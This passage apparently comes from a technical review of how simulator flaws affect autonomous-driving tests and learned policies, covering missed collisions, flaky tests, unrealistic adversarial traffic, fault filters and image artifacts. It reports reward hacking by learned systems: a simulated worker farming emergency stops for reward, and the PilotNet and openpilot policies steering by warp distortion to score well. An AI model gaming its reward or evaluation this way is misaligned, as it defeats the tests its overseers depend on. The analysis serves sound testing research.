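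An ordinary falsification search discards collisions that the detector misses, because it counts them as safe runs. ICSFuzz therefore starts from collisions that the detector does report, such as a car at 20 m/s hitting the back of one at 10 m/s. It then changes the angle, speed and distance in small steps, and stops after a set number of runs without any collision. The starting scenarios cover cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and include lane changes and intersections.

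The researchers ran each search for 36 hours on CARLA 0.9.13. ICSFuzz found 473 ignored collisions of ten types. DriveFuzz, to which they had added the same overlap check, found 12 of three types. A version of ICSFuzz that started from collision-free scenarios found 148, and another that started from scenarios with collisions but changed them at random found 65. CARLA's developers confirmed all the ignored collisions and quickly fixed some of them. One received a CVE identifier, the label for an entry in a public catalog of security flaws.

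The 473 cases represent fewer than 473 separate bugs. Many of them probably differ only slightly in angle or speed, so the ten types are a better measure of how varied the problem is.

A more serious objection is that overlapping boxes do not prove physical contact. A box around a bicycle has to be as wide as the handlebars, perhaps 60 cm, but the rear wheel is only about 5 cm wide, which leaves more than 25 cm of empty space on each side. A car's corner could enter this space without touching the bicycle, and reporting no collision would then be correct.

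The recorded outcomes answer part of this objection. In four of the ten types, the collision knocked down the struck person or bicycle or sent them flying, so the physics engine must have registered a contact that the detector did not report. The other six types involved only slight grazes, for which the overlap check is weaker evidence. The developers' confirmation makes it more credible, but comparing the exact shapes would settle the matter. Fu and colleagues give each type's share of tests rather than its number of collisions, so it is unclear how many of the 473 collisions belong to the four well-supported types.

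The check can also miss real contacts. If a car's corner enters a bicycle's box by 10 cm in each horizontal direction, the shared volume is only about 0.1% of the total. Any threshold above that would exclude the case, even if the car had hit the wheel.

### When the same test gives different results

A *flaky* test passes on some runs and fails on others, although neither the scenario nor the driving system has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a CARLA test in which the car avoids a bicycle on one run and hits it on the next. In another test, the car drives normally at first, but on the fifth run it veers off the road for no apparent reason, enters a parking lot and crashes into a building.

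Simulators handle rendering, physics and traffic in parallel, and the order in which these tasks finish can vary. The order can change even simple sums because computers round after each operation. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes how such differences accumulate during a run and can change its outcome.

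*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured the paths of cars and pedestrians over repeated CARLA runs and found deviations from the average of up to 59 cm. The deviations stayed within 1 cm only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision.

Three studies have measured how many tests are flaky. Amini and colleagues generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system, using CARLA and BeamNG, and ran each test several times. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) cut the routes of a CARLA benchmark into 128 shorter scenarios and ran each one ten times. They also ran 200 generated scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. Their later study used a newer version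 of CARLA, a different benchmark and more MetaDrive scenarios.

| Study | Simulator | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA and BeamNG, five set-ups | 1% to 74%, depending on the set-up |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 | CARLA 0.9.10.1 | 40 of 128 (31.3%) |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 | MetaDrive | 0 of 200 |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, later study | CARLA 0.9.15 | 96 of 220 (43.6%) |
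| Osikowicz and colleagues, later study | MetaDrive | 3 of 1,000 (0.3%) |

These rates do not all measure the same thing. The table gives Amini and colleagues' rate of *hard flaky* tests, whose verdict changed between pass and fail across runs. They also measured *soft flakiness*, the gap between a test's highest and lowest graded score, and found notable gaps in 4% to 68% of tests. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle on some runs and two on others is flaky by this definition, although it fails every time. The share of scenarios whose verdict flips may therefore be lower than 43.6%.

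The rise from 31.3% to 43.6% does not show that CARLA got worse, since the scenarios changed too. MetaDrive's low rate is not directly comparable because MetaDrive ran a different driving system in simpler traffic, without pedestrians or cyclists. More detailed physics does not guarantee repeatable results. Amini and colleagues found more flaky tests in BeamNG, the soft-body simulator, than in CARLA.

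The later study also looked for the point at which repeated runs begin to differ. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, this happened within the first three observations, which suggests that the differences come from how the simulator sets up a scene. Osikowicz and colleagues tracked how the differences grow by comparing two runs step by step and multiplying the similarities together. After 12 simulated seconds, the product had fallen below 10%. The product can fall this far even if the runs differ only slightly at each step, because 12 seconds contain 240 observations and 240 actions, and 480 factors of 99.5% multiply to about 9%.

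Some flaky results reflect real sensitivity to small differences in timing. In one CARLA scenario, a vehicle cuts in from the right. In some runs it pulls ahead of the ego vehicle first, and the crash is severe. In others it stays slightly behind, and the ego vehicle recovers from a milder collision. Such differences matter on real roads too, so discarding as flaky a test that fails three times in ten may throw away evidence of a narrow safety margin.

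### Which errors can a search exploit?

A search can repeatedly exploit a simulator error that recurs under the same conditions. It can't exploit random variation this way, but such variation can still produce false failures. Suppose that in 1,000 scenarios a real car would always pass a pedestrian with 0.5 m to spare, but the simulated gap varies randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the tester runs each scenario once, about six will show a crash. All six will probably pass when run again.

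Suppose one pedestrian model has a collision shape that extends 1 m too far. When the car passes 0.5 m from this pedestrian, more than 99% of runs will show a crash. An evolutionary search will soon fill its batches with scenarios that include that pedestrian. Averaging ten runs would cut the random variation from 0.2 m to 0.06 m but would not reduce the 1 m error.

| Error | On a rerun | Effect on a falsification search | Effect on policy training |
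|---|---|---|---|
| Collision shape too large | Same crash | Collects near passes as crashes | Policy may keep too much distance |
| Detector misses one kind of contact | Often missed again | Drops the scenario | Policy may learn to allow the contact |
| Objects overlap when they spawn | Same crash if positions are fixed | Collects the resulting crashes | Little to exploit, as the policy does not place objects |
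| Timing or set-up varies between runs | Result may change | Keeps the unlucky runs | Mostly averages out |

The ICSFuzz results suggest that the detector's misses are largely repeatable. Two versions of the tool started from reported collisions and differed in how they changed them. Small directed steps led to 473 ignored collisions, and random changes to 65. If the detector failed at random moments, directed steps should help much less. (They would still help somewhat, because random changes more often remove the collision altogether.)

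Random variation affects how many failures a search reports. A scenario that fails on 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The repeated search found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. An evolutionary search that never reruns the scenarios it keeps may also base new scenarios on one that did badly only by chance.

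Random misses can also give a policy a consistent incentive to collide. If the detector misses a certain kind of contact a third of the time, a policy in training receives only two thirds of the intended penalty on average. More training does not restore the full penalty, and the policy may learn to make the contact if doing so saves enough time.

Some artifacts combine both kinds of error. In the flakiest CARLA scenario in the 2025 study by Osikowicz and colleagues, a bug lets the car drive straight through a street barrier on every run, yet CARLA reports anywhere from zero to five collisions. Because the car always gets through, a policy could use the bug as a shortcut.

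### What has been fixed

DriveFuzz and ICSFuzz found their bugs in older versions of CARLA, and the developers have fixed some of them. However, Osikowicz and colleagues later reported that version 0.9.15 still has a known issue in its collision detection. They suspect this is part of the reason vehicle collisions were among the least repeatable results in their tests. They add that the latest CARLA release is meant to make simulation more deterministic, especially for traffic, and includes a few short tests of this. Those tests may not cover every scenario.

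In MetaDrive, the 2025 study traced inconsistent results to scenes that did not reset properly when several scenarios ran in a row. Explicitly resetting the simulator before each scenario solved the problem there, but in the later study 71 of 1,500 scenarios still differed between runs. Active development of LGSVL, a simulator common in earlier research, ended in 2022, so any remaining errors are unlikely to be fixed.

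## When is a simulated crash caused by unrealistic road users?

Even with perfect physics, a simulator can produce a crash that would not happen on a road, because a simulated pedestrian or driver does something no real person would do in that situation. A search that controls the road users may steer them into the ego vehicle. Replayed or learned traffic can also hit the ego vehicle without any search.

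### Why a collision reward favors careless pedestrians

Suppose a search controls one pedestrian at a crosswalk and is rewarded for bringing the pedestrian and the car together. The reward is the same whether the car drives toward the pedestrian or the pedestrian walks toward the car. A competent driving system brakes, but it can't stop the pedestrian from walking into the car's door. As the driving system improves, other road users therefore cause a larger share of the crashes.

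The crosswalk search by Koren and colleagues uses *adaptive stress testing* (AST), a method that they adapted from tests of aircraft collision avoidance. At every step, it picks six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four measurement errors, in position and velocity. The tester decides which states count as failures, such as any collision. AST measures how unusual an action is by its Mahalanobis distance M, which scales each number by how much it normally varies. If the numbers vary independently around zero,

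M = √(Σ aᵢ²/σᵢ²),

where aᵢ is one of the numbers and σᵢ² its variance. Koren and colleagues subtract log(1 + M) from the reward at each step.

This penalty is too small to rule out strange behavior. With their variance of 0.1 for the pedestrian's forward acceleration, accelerating at 1 m/s² gives M = 3.2 and subtracts 1.4 points from the score. Doing so at each of 100 steps subtracts 143 points, while a run without a crash loses at least 10,000. The penalty helps the search choose between crashes, but a very unlikely crash still scores far better than no crash.

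The pedestrian model is a bigger problem. The pedestrian's average acceleration is set to zero, so the most likely pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction, wherever the car is. A pedestrian who walks straight into the side of a passing car therefore incurs no penalty. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real behavior could depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attention, and leave a better model to future work. Rerunning the scenario in a second simulator would not reveal the problem if the pedestrian repeated the same movements.

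### Rewarding different crashes

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to make adaptive stress testing (AST) find more useful failures. In one experiment, two cars in a single lane approached a crosswalk at 11.1 and 12.5 m/s, with a pedestrian on each side about to cross. A run counted as a failure, even without contact, if the lead car came within 0.5 m of a pedestrian or the other car.

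The search returned 25 failures, the maximum allowed, and pedestrians caused all of them. Typically, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

The researchers then added a reward for failures that differed from those already found. To compare two paths, they cut each into n segments and took the average position c of each segment. The dissimilarity is the mean distance between corresponding positions:

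D = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖.

A new failure earned more the larger its average D from the best failures so far. With the same number of search iterations, the results were:

| Cause of the failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian came too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car came too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

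The ten new failures are useful. In four, the lead car braked too little for someone in the crosswalk, and in six, the second car followed too closely. But pedestrians caused 60% of the failures on the list, because the reward depends only on how much the paths differ. Two failures count as different if the pedestrians approach a stopped car from opposite sides. The counts also come from only one list of 25 failures for each reward, so they are weak evidence of how often each type occurs.

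A diversity reward may even favor simulator artifacts, because if a physics bug throws a car into the air, the car's path will be unlike any other in the list.

### Rewarding crashes that are the car's fault

In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues added fault to the reward using part of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it. They set the response time to zero, so for a pedestrian crossing at a right angle, the safe distance along the road is v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is the braking that the rules require. With their b of 0.7g, the safe distance at 11 m/s is 8.8 m.

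A situation is dangerous when the distances along and across the road are both too short. If the distance along the road became too short last, the proper response is to brake at b or harder. If the distance across the road did, the car only has to stop moving sideways. A car that drives straight ahead while a pedestrian walks into its side has therefore responded properly.

Let f be the fraction of time steps in which the car responded improperly. A crash counts as the car's fault only if f exceeds a threshold, f_crit, which the tester sets to at least 0 and less than 1. With a threshold of 0, a single improper step is enough. With a threshold of 0.25, a run of 40 steps needs at least 11 improper steps. The verdict therefore depends on the length of the run. At a threshold of 0.25, a car that fails to brake for the last 15 steps is at fault in a run of 40 steps but not in a run of 100.

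If a run ends without an at-fault crash, the reward is −10,000 − 1,000f. As printed, this formula lowers the reward for improper driving, although the text describes it as a sign that the search is getting closer to a crash. The minus sign before 1,000f may be a misprint.

The researchers sampled 1,000 runs from each of two trained search policies, one with the fault rule and one without, and kept the runs that ended in a crash. Without the rule, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. With the rule, the car responded improperly at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it did so more than a quarter of the time.

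In one of these crashes, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise that the search had chosen. The fault rule does not check whether a real sensor would make such an error.

The rules can also excuse poor driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 6 m in front of a car travelling at 11 m/s. The distance along the road was already too short, so the distance across it is the last to become dangerous, and the rules let the car drive on without braking. Braking at 0.7g would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 6 m/s.

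### A simulated worker who collected emergency stops

A search can also earn a high reward without causing a crash. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. Reinforcement learning controlled a simulated worker's walking speed and turning rate. The robot's controller predicted the worker's path, and in most set-ups a laser scanner triggered an emergency stop when anyone came within 1.25 or 2 m.

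The researchers decided in advance not to count a collision as a failure if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. A collision scored between 100 and 200 points for risk, depending on the speeds. Each step without contact scored zero if the robot was stationary and e^(−d) if it was moving, where d was the distance to the worker in meters.

At first, the worker's reward was the sum of these scores over the run. The worker learned to walk in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step back so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. In some cases this stalled the simulation completely. The researchers then ended any run in which the worker stayed in the scanner's range too long without a collision, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

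The arithmetic shows why this could pay. At a distance of 1.25 m, each step with the robot moving earns 0.29 points, so 350 steps earn as much as a collision worth 100. If the simulator ran at 20 steps per second, that would take 17.5 seconds, and runs lasted up to 30. (This ignores discounting.)

Huck and colleagues then rewarded the worker only at the end of each run, with the run's highest risk score. A second near miss now raised the reward only if it was riskier than the first. They found no further cases of the worker collecting stops, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the set-up. Searches with the new reward also found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the summed reward.

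This is a single case study with one robot, but the same incentive can arise in any driving test that sums a risk score over every step. Searches that score a run by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian avoid this incentive because they use only the most dangerous moment.

### Traffic that crashes into the car without a search

Suppose a recorded car follows 20 m behind the ego vehicle at 10 m/s under log replay. If the ego vehicle drives at 8 m/s instead of the original car's 10 m/s, the replayed car hits it after ten seconds, even though neither car braked hard and any real driver would have slowed down.

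In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such crashes are. They ran four driving systems in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. The reactive vehicles followed their recorded paths and speeds until something blocked them, then braked according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The researchers counted a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless the ego vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

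| Collisions in 656 paired runs | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Ego vehicle at fault | 113 | 139 |

Of the 195 not-at-fault collisions under replay, 98% were rear-end collisions and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so most were probably artifacts of the replay. According to the paper's abstract, replay also undercounts the collisions that the ego vehicle causes. This is plausible because a replayed car may hit the ego vehicle and end the run before the ego vehicle makes its own mistake. However, the increase in these collisions, from 113 with replay to 139 without it, was not statistically significant.

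Reactive traffic can instead avoid crashes that would happen on real roads. If every following driver in the simulator brakes in time, a car that brakes for no reason never gets hit from behind, and a policy may learn to rely on that. On a real road, some of those drivers would be distracted and might brake too late. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

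Learned traffic agents can fail by hardly moving. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a traffic model on recorded driving and gave it controls for safety, speed, acceleration and staying on the road. The speed score rises as an agent moves more slowly. An early version raised that score about six times as much as the main model did, but largely because its agents stopped. In that version, 75.9% of agents stalled, and average speed fell to 61% of the recorded average. The main model kept 94.7% of the recorded speed.

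Even in the main model, 65.1% of agents counted as stalled, meaning they moved less than 0.1 m per step, or 1 m/s. Recorded traffic also includes many parked and waiting cars, so the problem can't be identified from the stall rate alone. The researchers recommend reading any control score alongside physical checks such as average speed.

A rule that assigns fault for a crash can't establish whether the other road user behaved realistically. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows the driving benchmark nuPlan in treating a moving ego vehicle as at fault if it hits a stationary one. If a traffic model stops a car in the middle of a highway for no reason and the ego vehicle hits it, the ego vehicle is at fault even though unrealistic traffic caused the crash. A crash that isn't the ego vehicle's fault can also be realistic, since real drivers do run into the back of cars that have done nothing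 wrong.

### Searching for crashes that the ego vehicle causes

Many search tools fix the other vehicles' paths and speeds in advance, which produces results much like those of log replay. *ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment that generated 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, all caused by other vehicles.

Their own tool, AdvFuzz, lets the other vehicles react. Each one follows a *behavior tree*, a branching set of rules that determines its next maneuver based on the ego vehicle's position. If the ego vehicle is directly behind, the other vehicle slows down. If the ego vehicle is ahead in the next lane, the other vehicle first accelerates past it, which makes it less likely to hit the ego vehicle from behind. An evolutionary algorithm varies the starting positions and the weather.

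After each crash, a rule-based check assigns fault. The other vehicle is at fault if it hit the ego vehicle from behind in the same lane, or if it was still changing lanes while the ego vehicle kept to its own. Otherwise the ego vehicle is at fault. The ego vehicle is also responsible for violations other than crashes, namely crossing a forbidden line or failing to reach its destination.

The researchers tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, for 12 hours on a two-lane city road. AdvFuzz found 540 violations and attributed 470 of them (87%) to the ego vehicle. Four other tools each found between 92 and 260 violations, of which the ego vehicle caused 5% to 17%. On a four-lane highway, the ego vehicle's share of the violations AdvFuzz found fell to 69%.

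The percentages are not strictly comparable, because people judged the other tools' results while AdvFuzz used its own rules. Two of the researchers checked 268 of AdvFuzz's verdicts and found that 92% were correct. But about a quarter of the crashes that the rules attributed to another vehicle were not that vehicle's fault, so the filter would have discarded some real failures.

Many of the 470 cases also depend on very close maneuvers. By default, the other vehicles treat the ego vehicle as alongside or nearby when it is in zones 20 m long. Lengthening the zones to 40 m gave Apollo more distance to react, and the number of violations it caused fell to 129. AdvFuzz's rules do not account for whether Apollo had time to brake.

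*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker instead. The adversarial car succeeds only if other vehicles crash while it stays safe itself, so ramming someone doesn't count. On a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found an average of 155 such crashes in 1,000 samples, compared with 118 for a simpler sampling method. In a single-lane line of cars, reinforcement learning found 104 and the simpler method found 528. The researchers describe the learned attacks as more realistic, based on their similarity to a non-adversarial car's driving, but the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

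### Could anyone have avoided the crash?

Crashes can also be filtered by whether any response could have prevented them. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) counts a crash as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s², starting from the car's measured speed, would have prevented it. When the hazard was half a second away, 22% of cases in one of its datasets and 28% in the other were unavoidable by this test. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) discards a generated crash if every path in a fixed set of candidates leads to a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) applies the idea earlier, by limiting the adversary to situations that the ego vehicle could still escape, according to a learned estimate.

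A careful human driver can't do everything that is physically possible, so *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* uses a model of a careful and competent driver, based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. After a crash, its method, CARS, replays the other vehicle's movements exactly and lets the model driver control the ego vehicle's speed. If the model driver avoids the crash, the tested system is responsible for the original crash.

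These filters can disagree about the same crash. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s finishes a lane change just ahead of an ego vehicle moving at 15 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² without any delay prevents a collision if the gap is at least 1.6 m. A driver who needs 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 5.5 m. If the ego vehicle hits the other car, the verdicts are:

| Gap after the lane change | Rule based on position | Instant full braking | Driver with a reaction delay |
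|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Ego vehicle at fault | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| 4 m | Ego vehicle at fault | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| 8 m | Ego vehicle at fault | Avoidable | Avoidable |

Under the careful-driver standard, the tested system was responsible for 88.7% of the crashes that CARS generated, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other generators. CARS's adversary also moved more plausibly, exceeding limits on acceleration and similar measures in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13% to 73% for the others.

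However, the result depends on which model driver is used. Two alternative models could have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes. All three models could have avoided 73.8% and none could have avoided 2.2%, so whether the other 24% were avoidable depends on the model. The main model can only brake, so it is less suited to roundabouts, where the share it could have avoided fell to 57.5%. The comparison also has the same weakness as log replay, because the other vehicle repeats its movements even when the ego vehicle slows down, and a real driver might have reacted.

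### Should testers discard crashes that are not the car's fault?

The reasons for using a filter are mostly practical. Engineers can't learn much from a thousand crashes in which other vehicles drove into the car. If they tried to prevent them all, they might end up with a car that barely moves, and some collisions would still happen because a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car.

Real drivers break rules, and a good driver allows for that. If an oncoming car drifts across the center line, its driver is at fault, yet an alert driver on the other side may still have time to brake or pull over. A filter based only on fault would discard the crash even if the ego vehicle did nothing to avoid it.

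Filters that discard unavoidable crashes can also miss real faults, because whether a crash was avoidable depends on how far back the filter looks. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 10 m ahead. A car at 14 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 21 m to stop, so a filter that starts from that moment would classify the crash as unavoidable. A careful driver who had already slowed to 8 m/s would have stopped in 8.6 m. The one real fault that Koren and colleagues found was similar, since their car ignored people until they left the curb. A filter that considered only what the car could do after that point could have discarded the crash.

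Labeling crashes is therefore safer than deleting them. The label should record who was at fault, whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash (including by slowing down earlier), and whether a real person would have behaved as the other road user did. Engineers can start with avoidable crashes in realistic traffic and return to the rest if the rule or the driver model turns out to be wrong.

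## How do flaws in simulated images affect tests and learned policies?

A camera-based driving system reacts only to what its perception network detects, so an error in the image can cause a crash even when the physics and the traffic are realistic. Detectors usually give each possible object a confidence between 0 and 1, and the driving software ignores anything below a threshold. A common formula for the confidence is

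p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a score that the network computes from the pixels. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian in dark clothing has z = 0.4, which gives a confidence of 0.60. If the simulator renders the shadow behind the pedestrian too dark and z falls by 0.6, the confidence drops to 0.45 and the car no longer registers the pedestrian. For a pedestrian in a bright jacket with z = 3, the same error lowers the confidence only from 0.95 to 0.92, and the car brakes as before.

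A randomly chosen scene will rarely be so close to the detection threshold, but a search can find scenes that are. Suppose it varies the clothing, the height of the sun and the crossing point, and looks for the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. When the network detects the pedestrian in some frames but not others, the car brakes later and the gap shrinks, so the search moves toward scenes near the threshold, where a small rendering error can change the result. Some of these failures will be genuine, since the network may also miss a dark figure against a dark shadow in a real camera image, but it is impossible to tell which ones from the simulated image.

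### TrashFuzz: trash bins that look like pedestrians

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Adversaries*, searched for arrangements of roadside objects that make a car break traffic laws. Their tool, TrashFuzz, places objects such as bins, benches, trees and hydrants beside the road. Twelve rules keep the layouts ordinary. Most of the rules come from Singapore's guidelines for streets and trees, and others come from waste companies' advice on where to put bins. For example, a tree must stand at least 3 m from a lamp post, and a bin must not block the road.

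The search describes each object by its type, its angle and two position coordinates. It changes one object at a time, reruns the scene and measures how much closer the car came to breaking a law. This closeness is measured as a margin. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the car reached 90 km/h, the margin is 10 km/h. The next round builds on the change that had the largest effect on the margin relative to the size of the change.

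In the LGSVL simulator, Apollo 7.0 violated 15 of the 24 traffic laws that could be tested. It sometimes mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to move, or mistook two neighboring bins for one vehicle. In other layouts, the traffic-light software reported a red or yellow light that wasn't there, or reported green regardless of the light's actual color. Most of the violations involved hesitating or failing to proceed, but a false green can send a car through a red light.

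Some violations may not come from the objects. Sun and colleagues identified 82 specific ways to break the laws. Apollo broke them in an average of 7 of these ways with no added objects, and in about 20 with seven objects.

The researchers attribute the problems to Apollo's perception software because the camera images and lidar points looked normal and each problem recurred at least three times. Neither observation rules out a rendering artifact. A network can respond to details that people don't notice, and a badly made 3D model of a bin looks the same on every run. The objects came from an online store that anyone can contribute to, so some may be badly made.

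A smaller check with a different driving system, Autoware, in CARLA also produced misclassifications, including a bin classified as a pedestrian. This makes it less likely that a fault specific to LGSVL caused the errors. But both simulators use game engines, and both may render plastic differently from how it looks in photographs.

The false traffic lights may have another cause. Sun and colleagues think the objects overloaded the traffic-light software. They ran Apollo and the simulator on separate computers and kept Apollo's average delay below 0.1 seconds, but the delay could still have spiked briefly, and the team acknowledges that it can't fully rule out effects of the test set-up.

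Engineers would need a physical test to show that real cameras cause the same mistakes. They could put matching bins in the same positions on a closed road, drive past with a real camera in similar light, and run the same version of Apollo on the images. They would also need passes without the bins, to see which mistakes the bins cause. If none of 30 passes produced the mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. For the traffic-light failures, they should also record the computer's load.

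*Cam2Sim* (2026) uses a similar comparison for overall driving. It runs one driving system on a real road, in CARLA with ordinary computer graphics, and in CARLA with images from *Gaussian splatting*, a method that rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, semi-transparent blobs. In preliminary results from three runs in each setting, the car's simulated path was closer to its real one with the reconstructed images than with ordinary graphics. For the bins, engineers would also have to compare detections, because a car can follow the right path while misclassifying objects beside it.

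### How PilotNet's training images gave away the answer

The best-documented case of a driving policy exploiting image errors dates from 2019. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a research system whose single neural network turned front-camera images into a path for the car to follow. By mid-2020, the best version steered an average of about 500 km on highways before a human had to take over.

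PilotNet learned to imitate human drivers from recorded images paired with the paths they drove. Good drivers rarely drift toward the edge of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The team created more examples by warping images so that the car appeared farther left or right, and pairing them with a path back.

The warp assumed that the world is flat. Let c be the camera's height above the road and f its focal length in pixels. A point on a flat road that appears r pixels below the horizon is then at a distance of d = fc/r. If the camera moves sideways by s, that point moves by fs/d pixels in the image. Substituting for d gives

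shift = s × r/c.

The program could therefore slide each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its distance below the horizon, without identifying what the row showed. It left everything above the horizon unchanged.

This works for the road surface but not for a utility pole. The whole pole is at about the same distance from the camera, so all of it should shift as far as its base. Instead, the warp shifts the higher parts less, and the part level with the horizon not at all. This makes the pole lean at an angle whose tangent is s/c. For a camera height c of 1.5 m and a shift s of 0.5 m, the angle is 18°, however far away the pole is. PilotNet's early input images were cropped at the horizon, which left only the leaning part.

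A network can learn to steer by the lean of the poles without locating the lane. In training, the correct path was the one the human had driven, and the images were free of distortion only on that path. If the poles lean right, the virtual camera has moved right, and the correct path is to the left. On a real road the poles stand upright wherever the car is, so a network that relies on their lean gets no signal to correct a drift.

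### Better in simulation, less stable on the road

NVIDIA tested PilotNet in a simulator called the Augmented Resimulator, which used the same kind of warp. At each step, the simulator took the nearest frame of a real recording, warped it to match the simulated car's position and passed it to the network. Touching the edge of the lane with a wheel counted as a failure, and the main score was the mean distance between failures.

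At first, this score tracked performance on the road. In mid-2019 it kept rising, but the real car became less stable. The team got a clue when the tests accidentally included recordings of lane changes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly in those tests, which made sense only if they were following the human driver's path.

The developers' tuning contributed to the problem. They were guided by the simulated score as they added training data and adjusted the network's design and the sampling of data, a process Bojarski and colleagues later described as "essentially human-engineered gradient descent". The network itself was never trained to maximize the distance between failures. It could learn the shortcut during training, and the developers then favored the versions that scored well by using it. Tests that the developers hadn't tuned against might have exposed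 the problem sooner.

### Measuring how closely a network follows the recording

To measure the effect, the team drove the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of a lane and once near the right edge. They then ran PilotNet in the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should drive in the same part of the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortion should drift toward whichever side the human drove on.

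They called the tendency *model affinity to perturbation artifacts* (MAPA). Let a and b be the network's average distances from the lane center in the left and right recordings, m the mean of a and b, and A and B the human's average distances. Distances to the left are positive and distances to the right negative. The score is

MAPA = ½ × |(a − m)/A + (b − m)/B| × 100%.

In the paper's example, the human drove 1 m to the left and then 1 m to the right, so A = 1 and B = −1. The network drove 0.5 m to the left and then 0.5 m to the right, so a = 0.5, b = −0.5 and m = 0. The score is

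½ × |0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1)| × 100% = ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) × 100% = 50%.

The network copied half of the human's displacement. Subtracting m removes any constant bias. For example, if the same network also pulled 0.2 m to the left, then a = 0.7, b = −0.3 and m = 0.2, and the score would still be 50%. A network that always drives 0.2 m left of center scores 0%, so a low score does not mean good driving.

Networks trained on human paths and tuned for a high simulated score often had MAPA scores above 50%. After the team changed the training target from the human's path to the hand-marked lane center, MAPA scores fell below 5%.

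The human drivers' imprecision explains why this helped. Their distance from the lane center typically varied with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The distortion indicates where the human drove, while the lane markings indicate where the center is. A network that read either cue perfectly would have these typical errors:

| Training target | Using the distortion | Using the lane markings |
|---|---|---|
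| Human's path | 0 cm | 20 cm |
| Lane center | 20 cm | 0 cm |

With the new target, the markings became a better cue than the distortion. The team also picked each training image at random from several cameras, typically three, mounted at different points across the car. The same virtual position could then appear with different distortions, which made distortion a less reliable cue.

Neither remedy removed the artifacts from the simulator. Networks exploited the warp even on synthetic images of a flat world, which had no upright objects for the warp to tilt. Bojarski and colleagues attribute this to pixel-level effects that people can't see, so better geometry alone might not have solved the problem. They report excellent driving on the road after the change of target, but describe the earlier decline without numbers, so it is unclear how much the shortcut reduced road performance.

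### A more accurate warp with the same problem

comma.ai, the developer of the driver-assistance software openpilot, later found similar behavior with a better warp. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained policies on recorded images that a program had redrawn from new positions using an estimated distance for every pixel. Accurate distances keep a pole upright, but the estimates contain errors, the program has to invent whatever the original camera couldn't see, and reflections don't move as they should. comma.ai's companion post of the same title explains that some of these artifacts depend on how far the new viewpoint is from the recorded one, and that the policy exploited them to predict the correct action.

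To remedy this, the researchers limited the information that reaches the policy from the images to roughly 700 bits. An uncompressed color image of 200 by 100 pixels takes up 480,000 bits, so most visual detail is lost. But information about the distortion could still get through, because a sideways shift of up to 4 m in either direction, measured to the nearest 10 cm, fits into 7 bits. The remedy therefore depends on training that does not push the vision network to encode the distortion.

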